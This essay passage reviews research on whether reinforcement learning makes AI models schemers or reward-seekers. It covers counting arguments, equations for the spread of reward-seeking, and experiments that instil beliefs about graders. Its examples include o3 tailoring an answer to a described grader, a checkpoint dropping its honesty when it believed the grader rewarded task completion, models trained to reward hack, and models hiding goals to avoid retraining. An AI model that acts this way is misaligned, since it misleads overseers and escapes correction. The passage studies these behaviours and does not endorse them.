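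Pretraining also changes how many bits are needed to specify each goal. Specifying human values from scratch might take 10,000 bits, and a simple goal 20. But if a pretrained model already represents about a million possible goals, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The intended goal then takes no more bits to specify than the simple one, and the deceptive model still needs the reasoning that connects its goal to good behaviour. In *Scheming AIs*, a review of these arguments, Carlsmith (2023) also judged that any advantage from simpler goals was probably small.

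### Counting the possible goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to a counting argument. Many long-term goals would give a model a strategic reason to behave well in training, while far fewer goals match what the developers intended. Carlsmith doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely, but thinks the number of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take it seriously. Weighing this with other arguments, including the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that scheming requires, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training of a capable, goal-directed model would produce a schemer.

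Belrose and Pope (2024) reply, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Twenty unseen yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely right. If a network were equally likely to learn any function that fits its training data, it would almost never get all 20 right. Yet the small transformer that learned modular addition correctly answered nearly all of the thousands of pairs it had never seen.

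This is a good reply to any argument that infers a probability directly from a count, but it doesn't show that the bias that makes networks generalise also favours the intended goal. The pneumonia classifier also generalised to new scans from the same hospitals, and only tests at other hospitals exposed its shortcut. The equivalent test for a deceptive model is a situation where it believes misbehaving would succeed, which is much harder to set up convincingly.

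### Whether honesty comes first

*Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (Wheaton, 2023) makes the claim closest to relative learnability. To scheme, a model needs a long-term goal and enough understanding of its own training to see why it should behave well. Wheaton argues that the model would understand the intended goal before it met both conditions. By the time it met them, feedback would already have directed it towards that goal, so it would gain nothing by becoming deceptive.

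Wheaton's argument assumes an order of learning, but the measured orders concern other things, such as learning single-token frequencies before pair frequencies. Today's models have also read about graders, reward and deceptive AI before feedback training begins. They may therefore understand the training process from the start, in which case only the long-term goal would still have to develop. In the deep linear network, a weak mode with a large enough starting value was fully learned as early as a strong one, and a model's existing knowledge could upset Wheaton's order in the same way.

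Dearnaley (2023), in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, points out that sustained deceit is complicated, because a liar has to invent plausible claims, keep them consistent and separate from what it believes, and anticipate what the listener will think. Learning this from scratch should take longer than learning to answer honestly. But language models have already learned to deceive from human text, so further training would more easily reuse that ability than build a new one. Gemini-2.5-Flash evidently had the ability already, since it deceived readily when told to but much less when it only had an incentive. For such a model, the difficulty of learning to lie is a poor predictor of whether feedback will make it lie. Similarly, Qwen 3's ability to find loopholes didn't mean that it used them unprompted.

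Whether a model becomes a schemer or a reward-seeker may depend on whether training preserves reasoning that doesn't affect behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares schemers with fitness-seekers, a class that includes reward-seekers. Both have a single goal that applies in every context, and training may favour such goals because it reinforces them in more situations. But a schemer also has to check whether behaving well still serves its long-term goal. In training the answer is always yes, so the check never changes what the model does, and the reasoning behind it might atrophy.

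The closest evidence for atrophy is that weight decay removed memorised answers from a small network after it had learned to add. But memorising required more parameter norm with every training example, whereas a short check on whether to keep cooperating might require almost none. Those experiments don't indicate how quickly training would remove such a check.

### A model with learnability as a parameter

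*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, turns this kind of argument into equations. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it relies on habits suited to one environment, meaning a set of training tasks with its own scoring. In each environment,

average reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of reward-seeking rollouts, s is the average reward they earn and l is the average reward of the others. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. Either can include exploiting the evaluator, because both count only reward. The skill gap is s − l.

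To keep all three quantities between 0 and 1, each has a logit that training adjusts. Gradient ascent on the average reward then changes the logits at these rates:

- share of reward-seeking: a × p(1 − p) × (s − l)
- reward-seeking skill: b × p × s(1 − s)
- local skill: c × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

The constants a, b and c are learnabilities, the starting value of p is the initial propensity, and the skill gap is a difference in reward. These three causes are hard to tell apart in real runs, but here each has its own term. The equation for honest work and hacking had no learnability constants because behaviours in it never improved with practice. Here each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

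One way reward-seeking can win is by starting out more effective than the local skill. Say that 1% of rollouts are reward-seeking and earn 0.5 on average, while the rest use the local skill and earn 0.2. Reward-seeking is more than twice as effective, but the local skill gets 99 times as much practice. If all the learnabilities are equal, the local skill catches up long before reward-seeking becomes common. For reward-seeking to take over first, a has to be roughly 90 times as large as c.

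Reward-seeking can also win without an initial skill gap if its skill improves quickly enough to open one. With the same 1% share, b has to be more than 99 times c for the reward-seeking skill to pull ahead, and it must then stay ahead long enough for the share to grow. A forecaster who compared only the two starting skills would miss this case.

### Why varied training matters

Ratios of 90 or 99 seem implausible in a single environment. *Physics of RL* gets them by adding more environments. If a habit learned in one environment carries over to each of the others with strength C, then training on N environments multiplies its learnability by

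1 + (N − 1) × C

With 101 environments, a habit that carries over at half strength becomes 51 times as learnable as in a single environment, while one that carries over at 1% strength becomes only twice as learnable. Reasoning about the evaluator might be useful in every environment, whereas knowing the quirks of one programming library helps with few other tasks. Shared pathways outgrew separate ones in the gated networks through the same mechanism.

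In the example with a skill gap, reward-seeking takes about 90 environments to win if reward-seeking reasoning carries over completely between environments and nothing else does. It takes about 900 if only 0.1% of rollouts start out reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* calls the number of environments needed the critical diversity. A log-log plot of critical diversity against the starting share of reward-seeking rollouts is nearly a straight line. A low starting share delays reward-seeking, but a large enough variety of environments makes up for it.

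The result can hold even if the total amount of training doesn't grow with the number of environments. Spreading 10,000 rollouts evenly over 100 environments gives each local skill 100 rollouts to learn from, while a habit that carries over completely still benefits from all 10,000.

The effect of adding more environments depends on how well the reward-seeking skill transfers between them. If it transfers very well, adding environments always favours reward-seeking. If it transfers about as well as the habit of thinking about reward, adding environments favours reward-seeking when there is already a skill gap or when the skill is already very easy to learn.

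The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in their starting rates, skills and learnabilities. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and habits carry over more between nearby points. Across three arrangements of these points, the critical diversity again rose as the starting share fell. Only the slope of this relationship is very informative, because the post rescales each arrangement to give similar critical diversities at one setting.

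### What the equations leave out

*Physics of RL* describes several of its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic:

- Every rollout is either reward-seeking or not.
- A single number captures the tendency to seek reward in each environment.
- The effects of different environments simply add up.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward.

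Relaxing the last of these assumptions would favour reward-seeking. A model that writes better code out of habit can use the same ability when it reasons about the evaluator, so it would get better at reward-seeking without practising it. The equations also describe training on all environments at once, while a real run may move from easier to harder ones. The post reports that the qualitative results seem to be the same either way.

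The conclusion about variety also assumes that reward-seeking gets more reward on average and that it transfers at least as well as the direct skills. Readers challenged both assumptions. One suggested that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn than thinking about reward does. Another objected that the equations include no penalty for having a skill. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on the local skill in each environment, improving that skill might work better than adding the extra reasoning. But if one reward-seeking skill could replace many local ones, the penalty would favour reward-seeking more strongly than the equations imply.

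The same reader noted that arithmetic also carries over widely, though it isn't reward-seeking. Intended skills such as careful reasoning and checking are useful in many environments too, so varied training may strengthen them as much as it strengthens reward-seeking. The equations treat all honest work as "local skill" and so assume that the intended skill generalises worse, which is the assumption that most needs measuring.

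*Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as necessary for deceptive alignment, because a model can protect its goal from training only by reasoning about what training rewards. One reader disagreed, replying that a model might hide its goal only in safety evaluations, to avoid being retrained or kept out of use, without reasoning about reward. Reward-seeking also need not lead to bad behaviour, since a model outside training might do what it predicts a good evaluator would reward, even with no evaluator present.

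*Physics of RL* says that extracting these quantities from existing training runs would be "hopelessly difficult", and proposes small experiments instead. Researchers would pick environments where reasoning about reward gives a language model an advantage, and fine-tune the model to reason that way often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit. They would then train on each environment separately to check whether reward-seeking takes over faster when the skill gap is larger, and whether thinking about reward transfers better than local habits do. Training on several environments together would show whether variety lowers the starting rate that reward-seeking needs. These experiments would test the role of learnability in reward-seeking, as a test with equal rewards and matched starting rates would for accuracy and persuasion.

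### Measuring the pressures on a trait

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

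Apollo Research reports verifying the framework across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models, so it is better supported than the toy equations as an account of how traits spread. But it doesn't settle the older dispute, because we can know which pressures act on a trait without knowing whether a model will develop it in the first place.

A simulation by Soubki and colleagues illustrates the difference. They used GRPO to train a policy with a fixed table of responses. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each response and never on the trait they were tracking. As in their language-model experiments, the trait spread when it tended to accompany good responses. But a trait that none of the responses displayed couldn't spread, even if it would have accompanied high reward. Deceptive reasoning would therefore have to occur in some rollouts before reward could select it. A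 language model is less constrained than a fixed table, because training on one kind of response can make a related kind appear for the first time.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The most direct evidence on reward-seeking comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking by what changes a model's behaviour. A reward-seeking model acts differently when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. ("Grader" is their word for the evaluator.)

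Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough to detect this, since a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. Describing a grader in the prompt sometimes works. In one test, a user asked a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from late in training for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic news articles, papers and textbook passages that presented a certain claim as true.

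The coding tests used a choice between two equivalent ways of building a list in Python, a compact expression called a list comprehension and a for-loop. Teaching a model only that graders like comprehensions would leave the result ambiguous. If the model started using them, it might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like them, or be using them just because it had read so much about them.

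They therefore trained two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers for-loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = comprehension rate when the grader prefers them − comprehension rate when the grader prefers for-loops

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap. Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between the grader and users, between the grader and a fictional EU regulation, and among these other authorities.

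They applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, before any safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When neither party was the grader, the gaps stayed small and changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing facts from documents or more obedient to everyone.

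The method also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers had some reason to know. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to reward hack, and the hacking version had an average gap of 86 points, versus 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's largest gap favoured the party it had learned to please.

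### Honest for which reason?

The late checkpoint's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader. For these tests, the documents taught either that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The other test pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. In both, the early checkpoint behaved much the same under either belief, while the late one was far more honest if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

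Dependence on the grader is more concerning for honesty than for the choice between comprehensions and for-loops. A model that keeps its promises because it expects credit for them may stop when it believes that nobody is grading or that the grader rewards something else. Punishing dishonesty in training might then only teach it more about what the grader rewards.

But the study doesn't show why the model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect another goal, as a schemer would. Both kinds of model would produce the same grader gap, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. They also point out that a reward-seeking model can behave well throughout, and that a model can learn a hack such as skipping difficult tests by habit, without ever reasoning about reward.

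The trend doesn't isolate learnability either. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), proposes that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause, because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any scoring rule. That explanation is about reward, and the study didn't measure how much practice the model needed to learn to satisfy graders or compare it with the practice needed for the tasks. It also followed a single run, so it can't test whether more varied training would have made the trend steeper.

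Evidence from Anthropic points the same way but is less direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit an environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. However, a model can be aware of a grader without acting on the grader's preferences.

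vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically verified answers. Yang and colleagues had found that the same kind of training made an OLMo 3 model agree more with users' opinions, so sycophancy can apparently increase in this model family without a matching increase in reward-seeking. The failed replication could be due to a shorter or less varied training run or to differences in the starting model. Both explanations are consistent with *Physics of RL*, and one result isn't enough to tell which is right.

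The effects of trying to change a model's motives are also hard to predict. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers sometimes tell a model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, so that it learns to hack to follow instructions rather than to seek reward. In *Puria's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, Puria (2026) warns that this might instead reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to situations where the model sees such prompts. Both outcomes could produce the same behaviour in training, and Puria doubts that researchers can yet predict which one they will get.
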